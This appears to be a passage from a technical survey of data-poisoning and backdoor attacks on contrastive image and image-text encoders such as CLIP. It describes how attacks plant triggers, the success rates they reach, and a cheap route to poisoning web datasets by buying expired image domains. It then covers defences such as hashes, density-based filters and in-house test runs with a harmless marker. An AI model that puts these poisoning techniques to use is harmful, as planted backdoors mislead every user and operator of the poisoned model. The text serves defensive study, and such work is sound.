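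Carlini and Terzis paired the same photograph with many different captions. Training can match them more easily by moving the photograph's one embedding than by moving the embedding of every caption. The captions came from genuine training examples that mention the target class. These captions still appear with their original images, which probably helps keep their embeddings in place.

A recent experiment supports this explanation for backdoors. Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Native Success*, reproduced the Carlini-Terzis backdoor in a CLIP model initialized from OpenAI's released weights, then replaced one encoder at a time with a clean one. With the poisoned image encoder and a clean text encoder, the model predicted the attacker's class 99.99% of the time. With a clean image encoder and the poisoned text encoder, it predicted that class 9.9% of the time, which is chance level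 for the ten classes they used.

In a later test, the backdoor was also almost fully effective in a classifier trained on frozen image embeddings. In the original experiments, the backdoor could fail on a linear probe, but targeted poisoning affected the probe whenever it affected the zero-shot classifier. The later test used a different architecture, an already trained model and an easier set of classes, so it doesn't show which of these caused the different result.

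### Attacking through the captions alone

Later work has concentrated on making each poisoned pair more effective. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ToxicTextCLIP*, note that a caption about the target class usually also describes a background, which can suit another class better. Their method favours captions whose background fits the target class, then uses a text generator to produce more like them. The resulting text embeddings lie closer to the centre of the class, so they pull the photograph's embedding in largely the same direction.

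Yao and colleagues trained CLIP on a million pairs from Conceptual Captions and poisoned 24 photographs, each with 35 captions. The attack worked on 23 of the 24 (95.83%), while an older method worked on 15. On a million pairs from YFCC, a noisier collection of web photographs, the attack worked on 22. Success levelled off at around 35 captions per photograph. On Conceptual Captions, it fell to 75% when they left out the steps that keep the generated captions different from one another.

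The same paper plants backdoors whose trigger is a word or sentence in a search query. Each poisoned pair matches a picture of a boat with a caption about something else, with the trigger added to the caption. Afterwards, a query containing the trigger sentence returned a boat picture first 98.68% of the time on Conceptual Captions and 79.10% on YFCC. Zero-shot accuracy on clean images barely changed. Even random captions with the trigger added returned a boat picture first 64% and 67% of the time, so the trigger accounts for most of the effect.

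RoCLIP and SafeCLIP, two defences that change the training run, lowered the success rate of the single-photograph attack on Conceptual Captions only to 71% and 64%, respectively. Li and colleagues filtered out about 91% of the ToxicTextCLIP poisons, but the rest were enough for that attack to succeed 79% of the time, compared with 1.55% when they removed all the poisons.

For now, the high figures apply to training from scratch, and text triggers may be much weaker against a pretrained model. When Xiang and colleagues reproduced ToxicTextCLIP starting from OpenAI's weights, their strongest variant put the target in the top five results only 21.5% of the time, and adding the trigger to a query made the target less likely to come first. The 400 million pairs the model had already seen may have fixed the meanings of ordinary words too firmly for the poisoned pairs to change them, or the reproduction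 may differ from the original in some other way.

### The backdoor z-score

Estimating a success rate takes dozens of trained models, so Carlini and Terzis devised a cheaper measure for their remaining experiments. The backdoor z-score is the amount by which the trigger raises the similarity between two random images, in units of the normal spread:

$$z = \frac{\text{mean}\,\cos\big(f(u_b), f(v_b)\big) - \text{mean}\,\cos\big(f(u), f(v)\big)}{\text{standard deviation of}\,\cos\big(f(u), f(v)\big)}$$

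Here u and v are random images, $u_b$ and $v_b$ are the same images with the trigger added, and f is the image encoder. In a model with 300 poisoned pairs, two triggered images typically had a similarity of 0.78, against the usual 0.1 for clean ones. Carlini and Terzis put the difference at five standard deviations, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.14. (Their printed formula divides by the variance, but that would give a score near 37, and all the scores they report are below 6.)

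A high score means that the trigger outweighs most of the picture's other content. It doesn't show where the triggered images cluster, which could in principle be far from the attacker's class. Computing the score also requires knowing the trigger, so it is much more useful in controlled experiments than for checking an encoder someone else trained.

With this measure, eight models per setting were enough to see what makes a backdoor easier to plant. Model size had a large effect. Image encoders with 1 million parameters never acquired the backdoor, those with 5 million scored from 0.3 to 5.4, and those with 30 million scored from 5.1 to 5.9. Most encoders in use today have more than 30 million parameters, so there is no reason to expect their size to protect them.

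Even a trigger of 4 by 4 pixels, about 0.03% of the image, had some effect with 75 poisoned pairs, and making it larger than 16 by 16 brought no clear gain. The best placement depended on the number of poisoned pairs. The encoder learned the trigger from 75 pairs only if it was always in the same corner. With more than about 300 pairs, it learned the trigger better when the position varied, and then responded to it anywhere in the image.

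### Does the count matter, or the share?

Carlini and Terzis tested whether an attacker needs more poisoned pairs when the training set is larger. They held the number of poisoned pairs fixed and varied the size of the training set. With 300 poisoned pairs, the z-score stayed about the same from 50,000 training pairs to 3 million, although the poisoned share fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75, it was stable up to about a million training pairs and then fell. Within this range, the number of poisoned pairs matters more than their share, but a large enough dataset eventually dilutes a small number of them.

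Yao and colleagues instead kept the share of poisoned pairs fixed while the dataset grew. Attack success rose quickly once there were enough poisoned pairs and then levelled off, which also suggests that their number matters more than their share. Language models show a similar pattern. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for more than 80% success in fine-tuning, whether the clean data had 1,000 or 100,000 examples.

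As of late 2026, the largest published test on an image-text encoder seems to be the one in Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They trained one CLIP model on LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned web images, after replacing 1,000 images for each photograph they wanted the model to misread. The model put six of the ten photographs in the wrong ImageNet class. In a second test, nine of ten harmless pictures set off a filter for sexual content that relies on CLIP embeddings.

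These are the main results for making a model assign one chosen photograph to a false class:

| Training set | Poisoned pairs per photograph | Share of the data | Success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions, 1 million | 35 | 0.0035% | 96% | Yao and colleagues |
| Conceptual Captions, 3 million | 3 | 0.0001% | 40% | Carlini and Terzis |
| YFCC, 15 million | 15 | 0.0001% | 20% | Carlini and Terzis |
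| LAION-400M | 1,000 | 0.00025% | 60% | Carlini and colleagues |

The table gives weaker support than the backdoor experiments for the idea that an attack depends on the number of poisoned pairs rather than their share of the dataset. With five times as many poisoned pairs, the attack on the YFCC model succeeded half as often, although Carlini and Terzis describe that model as not much harder to poison. The LAION result would fit a rule based on share about as well as one based on count, because nobody tried fewer than 1,000 images there. The datasets, encoders and captions also differ from row to row. A cautious defender should assume the count is what matters, because the attacker would then need fewer pairs, but should treat this as an extrapolation for datasets much larger than 3 million pairs.

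### Getting images into someone else's dataset

All of these experiments assume that the attacker's data reaches the training set. Anyone can post a picture and hope that a crawler collects it, but Carlini and colleagues found a more dependable route. For reasons of storage, privacy and copyright, many large datasets contain only captions and the web addresses of images, so each user has to download the images again. Datasets are still commonly released this way. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) describes one example, CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs.

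Some of the domains hosting a dataset's images expire after the image URLs are collected. Whoever buys an expired domain can serve any image from the old URLs, and everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards receives the new image with the old caption. In August 2022, 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M were on expired domains. COYO-700M, a similar dataset, already had images on expired domains the day it was released, because collecting it had taken nearly a year.

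At July 2023 prices, controlling 0.01% of a dataset's images often cost no more than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images, forty times the number used for each photograph in the LAION test. Someone who buys the domains hosting the images can't edit the captions, so they need images whose existing captions suit the attack. The test replaced only images that already had suitable captions, and did so in the researchers' own copy of the dataset. The domains for each of the two tests would have cost at most $1,000 in total.

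People were still downloading these lists. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains per dataset, served no images from them and logged the requests. They counted at least ten downloads a month of LAION-400M and at least 29 of Conceptual Captions. They also looked for signs of an earlier attack by searching for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found none in LAION-400M and one in Conceptual Captions, which belonged to a domain reseller showing adverts. This is reassuring about those two datasets up to 2022, but the search wouldn't reveal an attacker who had posted misleading pages before the crawl.

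The proposed remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the image changes. The curator publishes a hash for each image, and the download program discards any image that no longer matches its hash. Six of the datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions, have since added hashes, and the most popular download tool can check them.

Rejecting images whose hashes don't match discards much of the data because websites often resize and recompress pictures. Of the 3.3 million original images in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small edits, would keep more of the data, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that passes. Neither kind of hash detects an image that was already poisoned when the curator saw it.

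Datasets built from snapshots of a site that anyone can edit have a related weakness. Someone who can predict when the snapshot will reach a page can edit the page just beforehand, and the edit stays in the snapshot even if someone reverts it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this could affect 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, and suggested taking pages in random order or holding the snapshot back until moderators have had time to correct it.

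### What to work out for a particular dataset

The first step is to count the pairs each outside party controls. Depending on the dataset, that party might be a domain owner, a seller or a user account, and accounts that plausibly belong to one person should be counted together. If the training program draws from one source three times as often as from the others, each pair from that source should count three times.

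Suppose a marketplace trains an encoder on 20 million product photographs with captions written by sellers, and the largest seller supplies 4,000 of these pairs. The 2021 backdoor result corresponds to 300 poisoned pairs if success depends on their number, or 2,000 if it depends on their share of the dataset. The largest seller supplies more than either figure. If all 4,000 pairs were poisoned, a filter that catches 91% of them would leave 360, still more than 300. Limiting each seller to 100 pairs would make a backdoor harder, but several sellers could cooperate. The published figures are also points at which attacks often worked, so a smaller number isn't necessarily safe.

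Such limits will not stop targeted poisoning. If three pairs can be enough, almost every seller can supply enough, so the team has to detect the poisoned pairs or make training less sensitive to them.

For a dataset distributed as a list of web addresses, the team should also count the images on domains that have expired or changed owner since the list was compiled. A changed image alone is a poor warning sign, because about 175 million images in LAION-400M had changed within months of its release, presumably nearly all for innocent reasons. Cases where both the image and the domain's owner have changed are rare enough to investigate by hand. If hashes are available, measuring how much data a strict check would discard would help the team decide whether to use one.

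A team can measure its own exposure by planting a harmless trigger in test runs that it never releases, varying the number of poisoned pairs, and computing the z-score for each run. The test runs can use a fraction of the data, since 300 poisoned pairs had much the same effect in 50,000 pairs as in 3 million. But they should use the full-sized encoder, because a smaller one could fail to learn a backdoor that the real model would learn.

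## How random cropping lets a trigger into an image-only encoder

Even without captions to falsify, whoever supplies an image decides what each part of it shows, and random cropping can turn any two parts into a positive pair.

A poisoned picture might show a dog on the left and, well away from it, a small printed square. In some training steps, one crop contains only the dog and the other only the square. The loss treats these crops as a matching pair, as it would two crops of the dog, and because they look nothing alike, it pulls their embeddings together as strongly as it did for false captions. The encoder can reduce the loss by giving the square an embedding like a dog's. A classifier built on this encoder may then label a picture of a lorry as a dog if the picture contains the square.

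Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*, designed an attack called CorruptEncoder around this mechanism. They worked out how to arrange the object and the trigger in an image so that random crops are most likely to separate them. They trained the encoder on a 100-class subset of ImageNet in which 650 images, or 0.5%, were poisoned. The attack succeeded on 72% to 96% of triggered images across four classification tasks, compared with at most 1.5% for a clean encoder. The attacker needed only three pictures of the target class. When they turned random cropping off, success on one of the tasks fell from 90% to 2%, about the same as for a clean encoder. This is good evidence that the attack depends on the crops, though turning cropping off also halved the encoder's accuracy.

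### When the trigger and the object share a crop

The first attack of this kind was simpler. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) pasted a coloured patch at random positions on half the images of one class (again about 650) in ImageNet-100, another hundred-class subset of ImageNet. They then trained encoders with several methods, including BYOL and MoCo v2, which takes its negatives from a queue of recent batches.

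The measure of success was how many of about 5,000 test images a linear probe wrongly assigned to the target class once each image carried the patch. Averaged over ten pairs of target class and patch, the count was 461 (roughly 9%) for MoCo v2 and 1,442 (roughly 29%) for BYOL, compared with about 23 and 15 for clean encoders. Two older methods that don't match views of an image, Jigsaw and RotNet, were barely affected.

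A patch on a picture of a dog often ends up in the same crop as the dog, so this attack may not depend on separate crops. Saha and colleagues tested this with MoCo v2 by showing the patch in only one of the two views, and the count fell from 461 to 52. They concluded that the encoder learns to detect the patch because it looks nearly the same in both views, and then associates it with the class because it appears only in that class's images.

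This is consistent with the results for CorruptEncoder. In the one-view test, both views showed the target object, so the encoder could match them by the object and ignore the patch. When one crop shows only the dog and the other only the trigger, the encoder can't match them without using the trigger.

Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, give a formula for the case where both views contain both things. Their attack, CTRL, uses a faint repeating pattern over the whole picture, so almost any crop contains some of it. They assume that the embedding of a poisoned picture $x_*$ is a mixture of the embedding of the original picture x and that of the trigger r, with weight α on the trigger. The similarity between two views is then

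$$f(x_*)\cdot f(x_*') = (1-\alpha)^2 f(x)\cdot f(x') + \alpha^2 f(r)\cdot f(r') + \alpha(1-\alpha)\big[f(x)\cdot f(r') + f(r)\cdot f(x')\big]$$

where the dash marks the second view. The first term compares the object with itself and the second compares the trigger with itself. The third compares the trigger with the object, so raising the total similarity also draws those two together. Its weight, α(1 − α), is 0.25 when α is 0.5 and only 0.09 when α is 0.1 or 0.9.

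The formula treats α as fixed, but the encoder learns how strongly to represent the trigger. If the trigger is in only one view, the second term disappears, which removes much of the benefit of representing the trigger. This would explain why the one-view test had so little effect.

Li, Pang and colleagues also found that as they made the trigger stronger, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 rose to 100% and then fell back to 0. A very strong trigger dominates the embedding, so triggered pictures form a separate group away from the target class. In a network trained with labels, the success rate rose and stayed high, because the labels link even an isolated group to the target class.

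The same mechanism can affect models that never use a classifier. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) studies models that sort unlabelled images into groups. It argues that a trigger visible in both views becomes a stable cue that the model ties to one group.

### Triggers that withstand training

Alignment helps the attacker, but contrastive training also hinders the attack in two ways. Augmentations can damage the trigger, and uniformity, the push between different images, separates the poisoned images from one another. This push is stronger because the trigger makes them similar.

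Sun, Zhang and colleagues responded in *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (2024) with BLTO, an attack that learns the trigger instead of fixing it in advance. The attacker trains a practice encoder on poisoned data and adjusts the trigger so that triggered pictures stay close to the target class as that encoder learns. The resulting changes are faint and differ from picture to picture, so the loss has less of a shared pattern to push apart. With 1% of ImageNet-100 poisoned, Sun and colleagues report success rates of 96% to 99.8% for three training methods.

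With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate was 82% at a temperature of 0.8 but only 10%, which is chance level, at 0.1. The drop would make sense if a low temperature concentrates the repulsion on similar-looking poisoned images. However, this result is hard to reconcile with the main experiments, where the same attack reached 91% on SimCLR, so the evidence doesn't support relying on a low temperature for protection.

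### Noisy Alignment

A picture of a panda is still a picture of a panda when someone adds a dog trigger to it, and the panda may decide the label. Chen, Gui and colleagues addressed this in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025). Let u be the embedding of a picture from the target class, scaled to length 1, and v the embedding of the triggered panda before scaling. We can split v into a part along u and a part at right angles to it:

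$$v = a\,u + v_\perp, \quad a = v\cdot u, \qquad \cos(v,u) = \frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2 + \|v_\perp\|^2}}$$

The second part, $v_\perp$, contains features unrelated to the target class, such as those of the panda. Suppose a is 0.5 and $v_\perp$ has length 0.87, so the cosine is about 0.5. Raising a to 0.7 increases the cosine to 0.63. Keeping a at 0.5 and shrinking $v_\perp$ to length 0.2 increases it to 0.93. A trigger can therefore succeed by suppressing the panda's features, without strengthening the dog's.

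In a single embedding of fixed length, one part can grow only if the other shrinks, so the two changes are the same. Separating them is still useful because it shows what the encoder doesn't learn from the earlier poisoned pictures. Training on pictures of dogs with the patch makes the encoder associate the patch with dogs, but doesn't train it to ignore a panda.

Noisy Alignment puts the trigger on pictures of unrelated subjects and combines each with a picture of the target class. When one crop shows a panda with the trigger and the other shows a dog, the target class, the loss treats them as a match. Other poisoned pictures have the trigger on a lorry or a teapot. These subjects have only the trigger in common, so the encoder learns to respond to it and suppress the rest. During training, the embeddings of triggered pictures did lose variation in directions perpendicular to u.

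Chen, Gui and colleagues compared the attacks using about 650 poisoned images in ImageNet-100. SimSiam, like BYOL, trains without negatives. The CorruptEncoder row is for an improved version of that attack.

| Attack | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 50.9% | 70.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| CTRL | 1.1% | 4.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| CorruptEncoder | 55.1% | 20.4% | 26.1% | 42.1% |
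| BLTO | 45.1% | 77.6% | 31.6% | 51.0% |
| Noisy Alignment | 84.8% | 71.4% | 97.1% | 64.8% |

Noisy Alignment beats the patch attack by 31 to 46 points on three of the four methods, but by only 1.2 points on BYOL, where BLTO scores higher than both. An attacker who controls the whole training run can do better, reaching 94% to 98% success on all four methods.

The table doesn't show that suppressing the original subject is what makes the difference, because the attacks also differ in other ways. A test on CLIP comes closer. Chen, Gui and colleagues trained a model on 50,000 captioned pictures, 250 of them poisoned. When they put the trigger on pictures of the target class, with captions to match, the attack succeeded 87.1% of the time. When they put it on unrelated pictures and used the same kind of caption, it succeeded every time. (They give the poisoning rate as 0.05%, but 250 out of 50,000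 is 0.5%.)

The image-only version needs far more poisoned data than the CLIP backdoor of 2021, which required poisoning 0.01% of 3 million pairs. On MoCo v2, the attack's success rate passed 50% with 0.2% of the data poisoned and reached about 95% with 1%. The trigger is also larger, with a standard patch of 50 by 50 pixels that covers about 5% of a picture of the usual size. A patch 30 pixels wide reduced the success rate to 53%, and one 10 pixels wide had almost no effect.

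These rates come from small datasets, and it's unclear how they carry over to large ones. When Saha and colleagues patched every picture of one dog breed in the full ImageNet, 0.1% of the data, the probe assigned about 2% of patched test images to that breed, compared with 0.1% for a clean encoder. Many of the other errors went to similar breeds, so counting only one breed understates the effect. None of these papers tests a few hundred poisoned pictures among tens of millions, the case that matters most for a large web dataset.

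### Why published success rates disagree

For MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100, the patch attack's success rate is about 9% in the original paper, 5.5% in Zhang and colleagues' comparison and 50.9% in the table above. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) re-tested six image-only attacks in one framework and found the patch attack close to chance on ImageNet-100. The papers differ in training length, how they train the classifier and which classes they attack. The class alone can matter a great deal, as in Saha and colleagues' MoCo v2 experiments, where the count was 1,480 for tabby cats and 96 for pickup trucks.

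Noisy Alignment performed much better. Dai and colleagues measured success rates close to 100% on ImageNet-100 for three training methods and about 85% for MoCo v2.

A single augmentation, blurring, can greatly change CTRL's success rate. Li, Pang and colleagues reported success rates of 62% to 85% on CIFAR-10 and 20% to 39% on ImageNet-100, with pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Their augmentations didn't include blurring, which is common in contrastive training and removes faint, fine patterns. When Sun and colleagues added blur on ImageNet-100, CTRL's success fell from 35.6% to 1.0%, which is chance level for a hundred classes. Chen, Gui and colleagues used blur throughout, which is probably the main reason CTRL's success rates are near zero in their table. When they removed blur on CIFAR-10, CTRL's success on SimCLR rose from 22% to 81%.

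So CTRL's failure on ImageNet-100 doesn't show that a pipeline without blur is safe. Blur also doesn't stop every invisible trigger. BLTO still reached 99% with blur in Sun and colleagues' experiments, because they had included blur when learning the trigger.

An attack's measured success also depends on when in training it is measured. In three runs plotted in the Noisy Alignment preprint, CorruptEncoder's attack success rate reached 60% to 80% within the first 50 to 100 passes over the data, then often declined. The preprint suggests that the push towards uniformity may gradually weaken the link between trigger and class. Reporting the best checkpoint will therefore make an attack look stronger than reporting the last one.

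Dai and colleagues found that CorruptEncoder failed on CIFAR-10, which they attribute to clean pictures of the target class already in the training data. Those pictures can't be the whole reason, because Zhang and colleagues got their 96% result with the same hundred classes in both the training data and the classification task.

### Some triggers fool a clean encoder

A trigger's high success rate doesn't prove that poisoning caused it. Chen, Gui and colleagues found that BLTO's triggers worked 80% to 90% of the time on encoders trained on clean CIFAR-10 data. The learned triggers look enough like the target class to work without poisoning. For example, Sun and colleagues' target on ImageNet-100 was the nautilus, a shelled sea animal, and the trigger they show contains tentacle-like patterns.

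Such a trigger is at least partly an adversarial perturbation. It would keep most of its effect on an encoder trained without any poisoned pictures, so the attacker wouldn't have needed to tamper with the training data.

Chen, Gui and colleagues therefore also report BLTO's results adjusted for a clean encoder, apparently by subtracting the clean encoder's rate. The adjustment lowers BLTO's success rate from 99.1% to 13.1% on CIFAR-10 with MoCo v2, and from 77.6% to 47.1% on ImageNet-100 with BYOL, well below Noisy Alignment's 71.4%. Sun and colleagues report a rate of only about 10% for a clean CIFAR-10 encoder, perhaps because they tested it with different inputs. For Noisy Alignment's own trigger, the preprint gives clean rates of 8% to 9% on CIFAR-10 and about 1% on ImageNet-100. Both are near chance, so nearly all of that attack's success comes from the poisoned data.

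### Testing a pipeline with a harmless marker

A team can run the same comparison on its own pipeline by training two encoders with identical settings, one on the unmarked data and one on a private copy in which some pictures of one class carry a distinctive patch. The patch appears nowhere in the original data, and the team never releases the encoder trained with it. Both runs should use the production augmentations, since leaving out one, such as blur, could completely change the result.

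The team then trains the same kind of classifier on each encoder, adds the patch to held-out pictures of other classes, and counts how many of these each classifier puts in the marked class. In Saha and colleagues' MoCo v2 experiments, even the classes where the attack was weakest had about three times as many of these errors with the poisoned encoder as with the clean one. A ratio of three or more that recurs across several classes and patches should worry a team, even if the absolute rate is only 2%. A smaller gap may be chance, because two clean training runs also differ a little. The team can measure that difference by training a second clean encoder.

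If both encoders often put marked pictures in the target class, the patch itself resembles that class, and the team needs a different patch. If the rate is high halfway through training but low at the end, the pipeline is still vulnerable, because a shorter run would have produced a backdoored encoder.

Measuring classification errors can also miss a weak backdoor. Dai and colleagues found that pictures containing the trigger had unusually similar embeddings regardless of their content, even when the attack had a low success rate. They use this to protect datasets. An owner adds a marker to the dataset before releasing it, and later checks whether a suspect model responds differently to marked and unmarked pictures. The backdoor z-score from the CLIP experiments measures the same kind of similarity, so a team should compute it for both encoders.

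As with captioned data, the team can then vary the number of marked pictures to estimate how many an attacker would need. A test with a simple patch will probably underestimate the danger, because Noisy Alignment was more effective with the same number of pictures. If the patch has no effect, the team should repeat the test with a stronger published attack before concluding that its pipeline is safe.

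## Filtering poisoned examples out of the training data

The most direct response to poisoned data is to find and delete it before training. If that succeeds, a team can train any encoder on the rest. Researchers have built many such filters for labelled data. Most rely on the network either learning the poisoned examples unusually fast or placing them in a group of their own, but neither symptom is reliable in contrastive training.

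### Why filters made for labelled data fail

In *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Li, Pang and colleagues poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, then trained networks on each dataset with labels and with three contrastive methods (SimCLR, BYOL and MoCo). With labels, the loss on poisoned pictures fell much faster than the loss on clean ones, and for some triggers it reached almost zero within a few passes over the data. In contrastive training, the two losses fell at about the same pace.

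Anti-Backdoor Learning, a filter that isolates the examples with the lowest loss, works poorly in contrastive training. When it isolated 1% of CIFAR-10, it caught 92.8% of the poisoned pictures in supervised training but only 2.4% in contrastive training, where a random choice would have caught 1%. Isolating a fifth of the dataset in contrastive training caught only 63.6%.

Filters that look for a separate group of poisoned examples also did badly. One of them, SCAn, tests whether a class looks like a mixture of two populations. At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught 66.5% of the poisoned images in supervised training and 28% in contrastive training.

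To measure how far the groups mix, Li and colleagues defined an entanglement ratio. They take clean pictures from the target class and find the k nearest neighbours of each in a pool with equal numbers of pictures from every class, plus the same number of poisoned pictures, which count as an extra class. The ratio for a class c is

$$\text{ER}(c) = \frac{\text{average number of the } k \text{ neighbours that belong to } c}{k}$$

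CIFAR-10's ten classes and the poisoned group make eleven groups, so each ratio would be about 9% if the embeddings were random. The poisoned group's ratio was about the same as an unrelated class's in supervised training, but much higher in contrastive training. With MoCo on CIFAR-100, about 31% of the neighbours were poisoned, and roughly the same share came from the target class.

In supervised learning, labels tie poisoned pictures to the target class even when the pictures form an isolated group, so the network can ignore everything in them except the trigger. A contrastive encoder is trained without labels, so it has to represent both the trigger, which connects the poisoned pictures to one another, and their ordinary content, which places them near the target class.

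The experiments fit this account. With a strong trigger in supervised training, the embeddings of poisoned pictures kept almost no information about the original content. In contrastive training, the entanglement ratio rose and then fell as the trigger grew stronger, much as the attack's success rate did. But these attacks all put the trigger on pictures of the target class. A CLIP backdoor pairs pictures of any subject with false captions, so its poisoned pictures may not mix with the target class in the same way.

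### Dense clusters and isolated points

Poisoned pictures can be mixed in with a class and still be unusual. Li and colleagues found that pictures with the trigger clustered much more tightly than the pictures of any clean class, so they tried deleting the densest clusters and retraining SimCLR on the rest of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures.

| Poisoned pictures | Caught | Missed (approx.) | Clean pictures deleted | Attack success after retraining |
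|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 96.6% | 17 | 10.2% | 13.3% |
| 500 | 80.1% | 100 | 0.4% | 43.8% |
| 2,500 | 98.8% | 30 | 9.8% | 19.9% |
| 2,500 | 97.8% | 55 | 0.4% | 59.8% |

The last row has one of the best catch rates but the worst outcome. A filter's catch rate is therefore weak evidence of safety unless we also know how many poisoned examples the filter left in the data.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, do nearly the opposite for CLIP and delete the most isolated points. They first train a CLIP model on the untrusted data. For each image, they then embed a random batch of 2,048 pairs and find the 16 images or captions in the batch closest to that image. The distance to the sixteenth is the image's k-distance, with k = 16. A large k-distance means the image has a sparse neighbourhood.

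Some harmless regions of the space are sparse as well, so it helps to compare a point with its neighbours. The simplified local outlier factor, SLOF, does this by dividing the k-distance of the point q by that of each neighbour o and averaging:

$$\text{SLOF}(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

With k = 3, a poisoned image might have a k-distance of 0.9 and neighbours with k-distances of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Dividing 0.9 by each of these gives ratios of 2.25, 1.8 and 1.5, and the score is their average, 1.85. A clean image with a k-distance of 0.5 and the same neighbour k-distances has ratios of 1.25, 1 and 0.83 and a score of 1.03, which is within the normal range around 1.

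A refinement called DAO raises each ratio to the power of the local dimension around that neighbour. On a flat surface, doubling the radius of a circle quadruples the number of points inside it, so the dimension is 2 and a distance ratio of 2 means a density ratio of 4. If the dimension is 2 everywhere, the poisoned image's score in the example rises to 3.52 and the clean image's only to 1.09.

One filter deletes dense clusters and the other deletes isolated points, largely because their comparisons include different numbers of poisoned images. Huang and colleagues mostly poisoned 0.01% to 0.1% of the data, so a batch of 2,048 has at most about two poisoned images, and their nearest neighbours are clean and far away. With 10% poisoned, a batch has about 200, which are one another's neighbours. At that rate, SLOF ranked a poisoned image above a clean one only 63% of the time, where guessing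 gives 50%. Using 256 neighbours instead of 16 brought this back to almost 100%.

### How well the density scores work

The most useful figure for a defender is the share of clean pairs that a filter flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the poisoned ones. Huang and colleagues report these shares for DAO on the 2.3 million Conceptual Captions pairs they could still download. ViT-B/16 is a transformer, which is now the more common design for image encoders.

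| Attack | False alarms with ResNet-50 | False alarms with ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch, false captions | 0.28% | 30.33% |
| Small patch, true captions | 11.45% | 79.76% |
| Faint picture laid over the image | 0.03% | 71.68% |
| Photo filter | 0.27% | 20.04% |
| Three triggers, several targets | 4.30% | 55.10% |
| Targeted poisoning | 0.06% | 6.82% |

The paper doesn't explain the very large difference between the encoders. The plain k-distance did much better in one case, flagging only 0.07% of clean pairs for the faint overlaid picture with ViT-B/16. Both encoders were weak by current standards, with about 16% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, so a well-trained transformer might behave differently. Huang and colleagues suggest filtering with a ResNet-50, then training whatever encoder the team wants on the filtered data.

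Scoring the whole dataset took 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs, compared with 4.1 hours for ABL and 11.2 hours for another older filter. The 15 minutes don't include training the first CLIP model, which took about 100 GPU-hours. The filter compares each image with a batch of fixed size, so the scoring time should grow in proportion to the dataset. At the same speed, the four GPUs would score 400 million pairs in about two days, and training the first model would again take most of the compute.

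Huang and colleagues also deleted the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and retrained a ResNet-50 model from scratch. The success rate of the patch attack fell from 100% to 0%, and most other attacks ended below 1%. The exceptions were the photo filter, at 9.6%, and the attack with several triggers and targets, at 15%. Zero-shot accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. Many of the deleted pairs were probably useless anyway. For example, the dataset contains placeholder images for pictures that are no longer available, still paired with the original captions.

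Later comparisons differ on how reliable these scores are. In *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine backdoors on Conceptual Captions with 0.5% of the data poisoned, setting each filter's threshold to catch every poisoned pair. DAO then flagged 7.85% of clean pairs on average, compared with 45.84% for a filter based on the similarity between image and caption and 5.79% for their own filter, CASCADE. CASCADE finds the 100 pairs whose captions fit their images worst, then looks for other captions that resemble those 100. When the researchers adapted the trigger to fit the target and varied the captions' wording, CASCADE flagged about 11% of clean pairs.

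However, their figures for DAO can't all be right. In their table, DAO catches every poisoned pair from one attack with a false-alarm rate of 3.33%. Every poisoned pair would then outrank at least 96.67% of the clean ones, but the same table lists the chance that a poisoned pair outranks a clean one as 84.5%. In the TraceGuard experiments, a different team, Li and colleagues, found that a density filter did little better than chance on several other attacks.

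### A backdoor nobody planted

When Huang and colleagues ran the detector on the original Conceptual Captions data, some of the top-ranked images looked very similar and had the same caption, "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". There were 798 of them, about 0.03% of the dataset and more than twice the 300 pairs that Carlini and Terzis used for their backdoor.

The researchers searched for a pattern that moves any picture's embedding towards that caption, to test whether models had learned these images as a trigger. The pattern they recovered redirected 92.4% of ImageNet test images in their own model. In a public OpenCLIP model trained on a larger dataset, CC12M, the success rate was 98.9%.

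Such a search could also produce an ordinary adversarial pattern that works on any model, so they repeated it with "a photo of great white shark" as the target caption. The two patterns they found worked 45% and 13% of the time. This supports the backdoor explanation but doesn't settle it, because the cake search started from a picture of the cake and the shark searches started from random noise. Either way, repetitive web data can apparently give a model a weakness much like a planted one, which anyone who noticed it could exploit.

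### PatchSearch

Image-only datasets have no captions to compare, but a trigger patch still works when moved to a different picture, which can help identify it. *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2023) uses this property in a filter called PatchSearch.

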